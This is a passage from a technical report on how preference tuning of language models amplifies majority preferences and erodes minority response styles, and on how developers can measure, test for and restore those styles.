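The last step uses the Bradley-Terry model, under which a share p of raters prefers the first response. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives this result for both RLHF and DPO, which have the same optimal policy.

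Suppose a model gives two responses equally often before tuning, 60% of raters prefer the first, and β is 0.1. The raters' odds are 1.5 to 1. Tuning raises these odds to the power 1/β, or 10, which makes them about 57.7 to 1. The tuned model therefore gives the first response 98.3% of the time.

| Raters who prefer the first response | Its share of answers at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
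| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. In the invented example, 92% of users prefer A to B. If the model wrote both equally often before tuning, the formula predicts that tuning at β = 0.1 would leave one B answer for every 40 billion A answers.

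*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL penalty prevents complete collapse, because every response the reference model can produce keeps some probability. But that probability can be so small, such as one in 40 billion, that the people who wanted the response will almost never see it.

The formula describes the end point of ideal training. Developers usually stop earlier, and real reward models predict raters' preferences imperfectly, so actual models should shift less than the formula predicts. β means little without the scale of the rewards, since doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β.

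Developers sometimes want amplification. If all the raters agree that one answer is better but 40% of them click carelessly, the model should give that answer nearly every time. Slocum and colleagues make this point about their own training data, in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, probably in large part because of noise. But sincere disagreement produces the same reward scores, so tuning amplifies the majority's lead in that case too.

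### The pull of the original model

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, had earlier introduced the term "preference collapse" for cases in which a tuned model virtually disregards minority preferences. They attribute it to the reference model's probabilities, a different part of the same formula. If raters are evenly split between two responses but the reference model gives the first one 99% of the time, the tuned model does too, whatever the value of β.

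No single value of β both reproduces the raters' proportions and substantially raises the share of preferred responses that the reference model rarely gives. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a response that the reference model gives only 1% of the time. At β = 1, tuning raises its share to just 1.5%. At β = 0.1, its share reaches 37%, but the same setting turns other 60 to 40 splits into near-certainties.

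Xiao and colleagues tested two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, by generating pairs of responses to the same prompt. The reference models usually made one response overwhelmingly more likely than the other, while the reward models' preferences were much more even. Differences in length may explain this, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks with each token. The result doesn't show that the models favored one style over another as heavily, because these are probabilities of exact texts, and long answers can be common as a group even if each one is very unlikely.

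Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that maximizing average reward itself causes the collapse. An answer that the model already gives often contributes more to the average, so training adjusts it more strongly. If two answers are equally good and both beat a third, training widens the lead of the one that starts out more common. On this account, the KL penalty only slows the collapse.

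As the penalty's weight, β, approaches zero, the formula gives the highest-scoring response every time, even if only 51% of raters prefer it. Slocum and colleagues therefore seem to be right about the direction of the penalty's effect. Their algebra shows that β controls both how varied the answers are and how closely they follow the reference model, so a developer can't adjust one without the other. That is a narrower finding than their description of the penalty as the cause of the lost variety.

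### Remedies and how far they go

Slocum and colleagues therefore split the penalty in two. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, has one weight, α, for variety and another, β, for staying close to the reference model. The best policy satisfies

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, p^{1/\alpha}$$

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary RLHF or DPO. With β at 0.1 and two responses that start out equally likely, a 60 to 40 split in preferences leads the tuned model to produce the majority's choice 88% of the time at α = 0.2 and 60% of the time at α = 1.

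A high α also weakens the influence of what the model learned before tuning. At α = 1 and β = 0.1, an answer that was originally a million times rarer than another becomes only about four times rarer, ignoring the effect of the ratings. Those rare answers include garbled text. Slocum and colleagues found that quality began to fall at high values of α, although much less than when they raised the sampling temperature, which makes each token choice more random.

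They tested the method on grade-school maths problems, where variety helps if a model has many attempts. On the hardest problems, with 128 attempts each, a model tuned with α slightly above β solved 58.3%, compared with 48.8% for ordinary DPO and 54.1% for DPO at a higher temperature. On problems of medium difficulty, ordinary DPO did better, at 85.3% against 81.1%. By the formula, the setting that did best on the hard problems would still turn a 60 to 40 split into 97.6% for the majority style and 2.4% for the minority style.

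As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues propose preference matching, which drops the reference model from the penalty and rewards variety directly, so that the best policy reproduces the reward model's proportions. The basic version made OPT-1.3B produce unnatural text. They then applied the method only to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model and kept the ordinary penalty for the rest. This reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

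The second figure comes from a run at β = 0.1, where the target was the reward divided by β and so already exaggerated the majority's lead. At β = 1, the reduction for OPT-1.3B was about 24%. The answers were also usually less varied overall than under standard RLHF, so a closer match to the reward model doesn't guarantee more variety.

Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by how often that kind of answer appears in the current batch, so common answers no longer get extra reinforcement. On a grid with four equally good targets, standard training settled on one of them, while the modified version found all four. To apply this to styles, a developer would need a reliable way to identify each answer's style.

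Another approach is to stop ranking acceptable answers against each other. In *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) train AI agents on sets of actions from the same point in a task. The training favors every successful action over every failed one, but divides probability among the successful ones according to a fixed target. At their usual setting, two successful actions that the reference model chose in a ratio of 9 to 1 would get a target ratio of 3 to 1. The trained agents solved more tasks, and in more ways, than agents trained with the alternatives tested. A developer could treat styles A and B as two successful options, but the researchers did not test styles.

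Like a 5% floor, even a perfect proportional mix does little for the minority directly, because most of the B answers go to people who prefer A. Keeping B in the mix helps because later steps can still find it and give it to the users who prefer it.

### Variety lost before any preference step

The formula covers only the preference step, and a model may have lost much of its variety by then. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety in 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model family with published versions from each training stage. They gave each version prompts from 15 tasks, including summaries, code, maths, stories and contested questions, and collected 16 answers per prompt. Their four metrics measured word variety, differences in meaning, contradictions between answers, and the effective number of distinct answers.

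The versions belong to three model lines that start from the same base model. Think models write out their reasoning before answering, Instruct models answer directly, and RL-Zero models are trained directly with reinforcement learning, without example answers or preference pairs. The table shows how much the variety of meaning changed, averaged over the tasks, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

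| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In the Think line, nearly all of the loss happened during supervised fine-tuning, when the model was copying example answers and before anyone had compared its responses. Two models had written those examples, so the Think model learned to imitate a narrow range of answers. The Instruct examples came from a wider set of sources and left more variety, which DPO then reduced. A developer who looks only at preference tuning would therefore miss most of the loss in the Think line and more than half of it in the Instruct line.

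The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Instruct training began from the Think model after its supervised fine-tuning, so the 38% loss is what remained after a partial recovery. On the typical task, the new examples restored about 40% of the variety that the first set had removed. This is good evidence that broader examples can help, but the two sets differed in other ways, such as the Instruct examples having no written reasoning and including calls to software tools. Both lines ended with similar variety, so broader examples at the start did not protect the final model.

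The RL-Zero result does not show that preference tuning by reinforcement learning is harmless, because most of these models learned from checkable results, such as working code, rather than from human comparisons. They were also much less reliable, solving 50% to 61% of the grade-school maths problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for the final Think model. They trained without a KL penalty, and the theory of Sinha and colleagues predicts that such training eventually collapses. Yet they kept 93% of the variety, which suggests that how long and how hard a developer trains can matter more than where training would end up if it ran forever.

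Measured variety also depends heavily on the metric. For stories, the Think line's variety of words rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The final model used a wider range of words to tell more similar stories. Neither metric measures whether a particular style survived. Two answers with the same content, one formal and one casual, may count as nearly identical in meaning, and a single style can include a wide vocabulary.

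### Removing errors and narrowing good answers

Some of the lost variety is harmless, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer kinds of wrong answer. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from genuine narrowing on six tasks with checkable answers by comparing the drop in variety among all answers with the drop among correct answers only. The drop that remained among correct answers was genuine narrowing.

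Genuine narrowing accounted for about 83% of the drop on a test of following precise instructions, and 57% to 64% on maths. It accounted for 38% and less than 10% on two sets of programming problems, where most of the lost variety had consisted of errors.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, reached a more favourable view of preference tuning by measuring variety only among outputs that met a quality standard. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks and sampled 32 programs per task. A program counted if it ran without errors, and two programs counted as different if they produced different outputs on the same test inputs. Preference-tuned models produced more distinct working programs than base models or models with only supervised fine-tuning.

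The preference-tuned models did so because more of their programs worked. Among working programs alone, they repeated themselves more than the supervised models. For example, a hypothetical model with 10 working programs, 9 of them different, repeats itself little. One with 24, 14 of them different, repeats itself far more but offers the user more choices. The finding is therefore compatible with the narrowing that Karouzos and colleagues found among correct answers.

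For creative writing, Shypula and colleagues had a language model judge the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair. They multiplied the difference between two stories by both quality scores. This combined score can rise even when stories become more alike. For example, a pair with a difference of 0.8 and quality scores of 0.5 gets 0.20, while a pair with a difference of 0.4 and quality scores of 0.9 gets 0.32. In their results, preference-tuned models scored higher on the combined measure but lower on the unweighted difference.

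Quality-adjusted measures like this make sense for programs, where anyone can check whether the code runs. They are risky for response styles because a judge that shares the majority's taste will give style B a low quality score, and losing B will then look like an improvement. A developer who uses such a measure should get B's quality ratings from people who want that style.

### Options that no rater sees

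Ratings can't favour a style that never appears among the candidates. If the invented model writes B in 10% of its answers and raters choose among four answers, about 34% of the sets contain a B answer. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the alternative to B, and tuning at β = 0.1 amplifies that mild preference. B's share falls to 0.19%, and in the next round of data collection fewer than eight sets in a thousand contain it, so raters rarely get the chance to choose it.

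Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) show in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that a similar gap exists before anyone votes. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. One answer was a language model's default, and the other three expressed different values, one at each end of a scale and one in between.

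Zhang and colleagues used two scales from research on global values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security, or "survival", to self-expression. In every country, people's choices spread widely over both scales. The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same prompts and scored the answers in the same way. In English, almost all the models' scores fell in the secular and self-expressive corner, which held only 41% of people's scores.

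That figure is somewhat rough. A language model classified the models' answers, and the main analysis left out every choice of the default answer, which may have made people look less satisfied with ordinary answers than they were. Even so, most annotators with traditional or security-focused values would clearly have had no answer to choose that expressed those values during data collection. When a model generated four answers by the usual method of sampling each one independently, only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included one that emphasized security.

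More randomness doesn't reliably fix this. Zhang and colleagues found no steady relationship between sampling temperature and the range of values in the answers. They instead used negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes similar answers less likely to appear in the same set. They did this with a simple prompt that asked one model to write four answers together and make them represent diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a security-minded answer rose from 30% to 53%.

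They also tested whether models could learn from the new sets. A language model picked the answer in each set that best matched a chosen value, and the researchers tuned models on those picks. With ordinary sampling, the tuned models beat the original ones on that value about half the time, which is no better than chance, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. With negatively correlated sampling from a single model, the tuned models won about 70% to 90% of the time.

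Zhang and colleagues tuned each model towards one value at a time, so the experiment shows that the new candidates let a model learn a preference once the developer has chosen it as the target. It doesn't show that a minority preference would survive if the developer pooled everyone's ratings. In the invented example, putting a B answer in every set would produce plenty of votes on B, but 92% of them would still be against it.

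A developer can apply the method to styles by asking for answers that differ in length, formality and structure, or by generating one answer in each candidate style. The second option is safer when the styles are known, because a general request for variety may not produce the style a small group wants.

Zhang and colleagues used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, and 2,582 prompts have votes from ten or more people. Because the dataset includes individual votes, it is better suited than most to testing whether people who disagree with the majority agree with each other.

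### General variety and valued styles

A model's answers can become more varied overall even as a particular style disappears. Suppose a model writes 90% of its answers in style A and 10% in style B, and after training it writes half in A and half in C. Its answers are now more varied by any ordinary measure, but B is gone, and the minority who valued it gain almost nothing from C.

| Study | What it measured | Whether it identified who wanted it |
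|---|---|---|
| Karouzos and colleagues | Spread of words, meanings and claims | No |
| Shypula and colleagues | Distinct working programs, and stories weighted by judged quality | No |
| Slocum and colleagues | Spread of answers and opinions, and success over many maths attempts | No |
| Xiao and colleagues | Match with a reward model's preferences | No, only a pooled score |
| Zhang and colleagues | Presence of answers that express particular values | Yes, through the survey |

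Only the last study connects the missing answers to people who chose them, and it examines values rather than response styles. Karouzos and colleagues state that their metrics can detect narrowing but can't identify which perspectives have disappeared. The dialect study by Kou and colleagues tracks a style but doesn't measure who wants it. The claim that preference tuning removes styles valued by known groups therefore rests mainly on the formula, and general losses of variety support it only indirectly.

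### Tuning with the user's choice in the prompt

The same amplification can help a small group if the prompt contains the user's style setting, because the reward model and the tuned model can then distinguish requests with the setting from those without it. Suppose 80% of the people who have turned on the setting for B prefer it to A, and the model initially writes B in 10% of its answers to them. Under the formula with β = 0.1, tuning raises that share to more than 99.99%, while everyone else still gets A.

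This is an inference from the formula, and it assumes the model learns the two cases separately. If only a few hundred of 50,000 comparisons include the setting, the model may respond the same way with or without it. To prevent this, the developer can recruit more people who use the setting or repeat their comparisons during training. The reward model also needs the setting as an input. Otherwise it will combine both groups' votes into one score, which will make B less likely even for the people who asked for it.

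## Testing whether a style is gone and bringing it back

Preference tuning can make a style very rare in a model's ordinary answers without removing the model's ability to write it. A developer who wants the style back first has to find out whether the model still uses it by default, uses it only on request, or can no longer write it well.

### Three tests

| State of the style | In ordinary answers | When a prompt asks for it | According to users who value it | Likely remedy |
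|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present by default | Appears | Appears | As good as before | None needed |
| Present on request | Rare or absent | Appears | As good as before | A style setting |
| Lost | Rare or absent | Absent, or a poor imitation | Worse than before | Fine-tuning, or an older model |

To check ordinary answers, the developer samples them with the product's real settings and labels the style of each one. If the style's true rate is p, the chance that n independent answers include none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible when the style never appears:

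$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a style appears in none of 300 sampled answers, its rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 samples, again with no occurrences. Sampling cannot practically distinguish a style that appears once in 40 billion answers from one that never appears.

The formula assumes independent answers, so one answer to each of 300 prompts is better than ten answers to each of 30. Suppose the model always uses style B on 2% of prompts and never on the rest. A test with 30 random prompts would miss the style 55% of the time, while one with 300 would miss it about 0.2% of the time.

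If the labeller misses one B answer in five, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.25%. If it mistakes 1% of other answers for B, it would label about three answers in 300 as B even if the style had vanished, so a person should check every answer it labels B.

Next, the developer asks for the style directly by describing it and showing a few examples. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, consider it reasonable to say that a model has a capacity if a prompt can evoke it consistently. By that standard, one good answer is not enough. If the model succeeds on all 60 of 60 requests, the same arithmetic puts its failure rate below about 5%.

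A model can produce a recognizable style but do it badly. In the experiment by Basoah and colleagues, raters recognized the dialect suggestions, but several speakers found them unnatural. The developer should therefore show people who value style B pairs of B answers, one new and one from before the change, unlabelled and in random order. If the new answers win 50 of 100 comparisons, their true win rate is probably between 40% and 60%. The group should also compare the new B answers with the default, style A. If they preferred the old B to A but don't prefer the new B to A, they have lost the style in practice.

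### The dispute over the Artificial Hivemind

Measuring how varied a model's answers are overall doesn't require the labels, but the scores are hard to interpret, as the dispute over one prominent study shows.

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues argue that language models converge on similar answers to open-ended questions. They sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 real user prompts. They used an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, then scored how similar two lists were, from about 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones. When one model answered the same prompt 50 times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

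In their best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for metaphors about time and reported only two clusters, a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. A sampling method meant to increase variety reduced the most extreme repetition but left most answers very similar, so the researchers called for changes in how developers train models.

In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues reanalysed these claims in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They collected 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of answers. The weaver appeared in 13.6%, behind the sculptor and the pickpocket, and another 23 comparisons appeared in fewer than seven answers each. (Some answers offered several metaphors, so the shares add up to more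 than 100%.) In answers from 43 of the original study's models, the river appeared in 90.2% and the weaver in 3.3%. The river dominates more than the two-cluster description suggests, but the models also use many other metaphors.

Most users would probably not see the other metaphors. Of the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river. Of the 37 metaphors, 26 appeared only in answers that listed several options, which five of the 15 models wrote most often.

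Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute what a similarity of 0.8 means. The original study compared its scores with those of randomly paired answers, which scored only 0.1 to 0.2 because the two answers in a pair were usually to different prompts. Any two relevant answers to the same prompt would score much higher. The reanalysis instead paired answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas.

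In the original study, 61% of same-prompt pairs exceeded a similarity of 0.8, even with the sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the share among different-idea pairs, so some effect remains. Language models also wrote the different-idea pairs, so a shared writing style could be raising their similarity too.

Neither study reports a comparison with human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot on three prompts but left out the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers. In October, *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 models with volunteers on a different set of 390 prompts in 13 languages. Average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between different models, and 0.657 between different people. Answers from the same model were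 also more alike than answers from different people on a measure based on shared letter sequences, so the gap doesn't depend on the embedding model. But each prompt had only about three human answers, and the study covered only models whose files are publicly available.

Jiang and colleagues showed that models' answers to the same prompt are very similar, and the reanalysis confirms that one idea can dominate. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a similarity above 0.8 doesn't establish that two answers share an idea, and that the failure of one sampling method isn't evidence that only retraining can help. Davey and colleagues' work makes it more likely that models really are less varied than people, but it doesn't settle the question for the original prompts.

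None of these similarity scores would reliably show that a response style has been lost. Suppose two answers with the same content have an average similarity of 0.90 if they share a style and 0.85 if they don't. If style B's share of answers falls from 10% to zero, the average similarity rises only from 0.891 to 0.900. Counting the style B answers directly, as the reanalysis did with metaphors, would make the loss obvious.

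A better prompt may bring out the long tail of rare metaphors, but this is much less useful to people who don't know what to ask for. If 1% of answers are in style B, someone who receives 30 answers a month has a 26% chance of seeing one. Even if they see one, they aren't told that they could have every answer in that style.

### Recovery by prompting

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of the metaphor prompt, such as asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery. All five raised measured variety in most comparisons. With the strongest rewording, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, so the rewordings may have spread answers more evenly without producing many new ideas. The researchers did not measure quality.

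In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead ask the model for several answers with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee. In 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, where typical means more probable under a model before tuning. They argue that tuning amplifies this preference. If the preference has the same weight as the KL penalty, tuning squares the original odds, so a 9 to 1 lead becomes 81 to 1. A request for one joke then gets the most typical joke. According to the theory, a request for several jokes with probabilities gets something closer to the range the model learned before tuning.

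In creative writing, the method raised measured variety to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of ordinary prompts and recovered about two thirds of the untuned model's variety. The measure used the same embedding model as the Hivemind study, but human raters also noticed the increase. They scored how much the two outputs in each pair differed, on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Prompt | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
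|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for one answer | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| Ask for several answers | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| Ask for several answers with probabilities | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

In *Verbalized Sampling*, nearly all of the improvement for jokes came from asking for several answers at once. Asking the model to give a probability with each answer mattered more for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, and sometimes worse than, simply asking for all the answers. Prompts that ask for several answers are useful when a developer doesn't know which styles have become rare. If the developer knows that B is missing, asking for B is more reliable, because a varied set of answers may not include it.

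Lake and colleagues question how much useful variety tuning removes. They compared Llama 2, an open model, before and after tuning. The tuned model's answers resembled each other more, but most of what they left out was unhelpful. The tuned model was also more likely to present both sides of a controversy in a single answer, while the untuned model usually took one side in each answer. On controversial questions, the average answer grew from 37 to 412 words. This change may help people who want an overview, but people who want a short answer have lost a style they value, even if no useful information is missing.

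In the same study, examples and hints about the content could also make untuned models answer much like tuned ones. The study didn't test whether a tuned model can still write as it did before tuning, which is what a developer trying to restore a style needs. But a developer who has kept the untuned model could prompt it for B and use the best answers as training examples.

### Recovery by fine-tuning

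If the model can't write the style well even on request, it needs further training or an older version has to do the job. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, show that supervised fine-tuning can correct both too little and too much variety. Their September 2026 study measures variety with the ratio

$$R = \frac{\text{chance that two model answers match}}{\text{chance that two human answers match}}$$

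A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as people, and a ratio of 2 means it has half as many effective choices.

Researchers trained four small models on people's answers to three opinion surveys. Before training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With more than about 3,000 training examples, all four stayed within 10% of human variety on every survey. Training on small datasets could move a model further from human variety. The model that started closest reached a ratio of 2.22 on one survey before recovering.

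For computer programs, the researchers compared structure instead of looking for exact matches. Two models started out more varied than human programmers and two less varied, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. Training on human solutions moved all four ratios closer to 1.

Supervised fine-tuning can restore rare answers because it penalizes a model for giving a low probability to something people actually wrote. The KL divergence used to describe best-of-n averages over the new system's answers, so deleting a style with a 10% share produces a divergence of only 0.11. Fine-tuning in effect minimizes the divergence averaged over people's answers, which is about 1.06 if the people being imitated use B 10% of the time and the model uses it once in a million answers. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the difference between the two matching chances in the ratio can't exceed the square root of this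 divergence, so a model that imitates people closely enough must also match their variety.

A ratio of 1 does not show that every style has survived. If a population uses style A 90% of the time and B 10%, and a model uses A 90% of the time and C 10%, both have the same matching chance. The ratio is then exactly 1 even though the model never uses B.

The result also depends on whose answers the developer uses. The supervised fine-tuning that removed most of the variety in one Olmo 3 line used examples written by two models. In the invented population, 3,000 examples from random users would include only about 240 from the minority. A developer who wants to restore B should collect examples from people who write in that style and include the style setting in the prompt, so the model learns when to use it. A style may need more examples than a survey question, where the answer is a single option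 from a list.

### Archiving and retesting

Restoring a style is much easier if the developer prepares for it when dropping the style.

1. Archive the instruction or model version, several hundred sample answers, and the ratings from each group with their dates. Record whether each group rejected the style or never tested it properly.
2. Retest the style on a schedule, and whenever the underlying model or the mix of users changes.
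3. If a group still values the style, offer it as a setting.
4. Track satisfaction and departures separately for that group.

An old instruction may produce a clumsy imitation of the style when the developer uses it with a new model. Users who value the style can notice this by comparing the new answers with the saved sample answers. Without those samples, the developer might conclude that users' tastes have changed.

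The archive should also record which changes would reverse the decision. In the invented example, B overtakes A on the pooled mean once the minority makes up more than a quarter of users. A launch in a new country or a version for screen readers could quickly change the mix of users.

A retest can be small if the developer can find members of the minority. About 74 new ratings per style from them would usually be enough to tell A from B. The developer should judge any style that started badly by its new ratings alone.

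Frequent retests create false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly favouring a useless style, running four tests a year gives a 19% chance of reviving it at least once. Requiring a second, independent sample to confirm each success lowers that chance to about 1%.

A setting helps only if people find it and recognize what it does. Someone who misses a style may not know what it is called, so the menu should show two versions of the same answer instead of just a label such as "Friendly". The assistant could also suggest the setting after a user has asked for shorter answers several times. To check whether this works, the developer can ask a sample of users to choose between unlabelled answers, then count how many of those who choose the restored style have the setting turned on. Usage figures alone can't show this, as the retirement of GPT-4o illustrated.

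### How departures hide the harm

When dissatisfied users leave, they stop providing ratings. This argument goes back to *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018), which models a system repeatedly retrained to minimize average error. Groups with higher error lose users faster and contribute less data to the next round, so the system may serve them even worse. The paper shows that this process can make an initially fair system unfair. Its remedy is to train for the worst case over all groups above a chosen size, which doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group.

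To see how this looks in the statistics, suppose the invented assistant has 100,000 users, offers only style A, and loses 3% of the majority and 6% of the minority each month. These rates are proportional to how many answers fail to satisfy each group. New users arrive in the original ratio of 92 majority users to 8 minority users, just fast enough to keep the majority at 92,000.

| Invented numbers | At launch | After one year | In the long run |
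|---|---|---|---|
| Minority users | 8,000 | 5,900 | 4,000 |
| Minority's share of users | 8.0% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Average satisfaction | 0.676 | 0.682 | 0.688 |

Average satisfaction rises even though neither group likes the answers any better. The minority's share also falls below one sixteenth, where a pooled test drops B before the group's own preference becomes clear. A retest on random current users would therefore be less likely to keep the style than the original test was. The developer should recruit from new users, 8% of whom still belong to the minority, and from people who have left.

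Tracking everyone who started at the same time shows the loss. After a year, 69% of the majority users present at launch remain, compared with 48% of the minority users. Comparing 100 users from each group would detect this difference about nine times out of ten.

If the developer doesn't know the groups, it can start with the people who often chose B before it was dropped, and check whether they leave more often than similar users who rarely chose it. This comparison leaves out anyone who would have liked B but never saw it.

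A higher departure rate doesn't prove that people are leaving because the style is gone. Minority users might be leaving because the assistant misunderstands their dialect, or because a competitor is cheaper. The developer can test this by giving B back to a random half of the group. If departures depend on satisfaction as in the invented example, about 4% of the people with B would leave within three months, compared with 17% of those without it. With 200 people in each half, the difference would almost always be clear.
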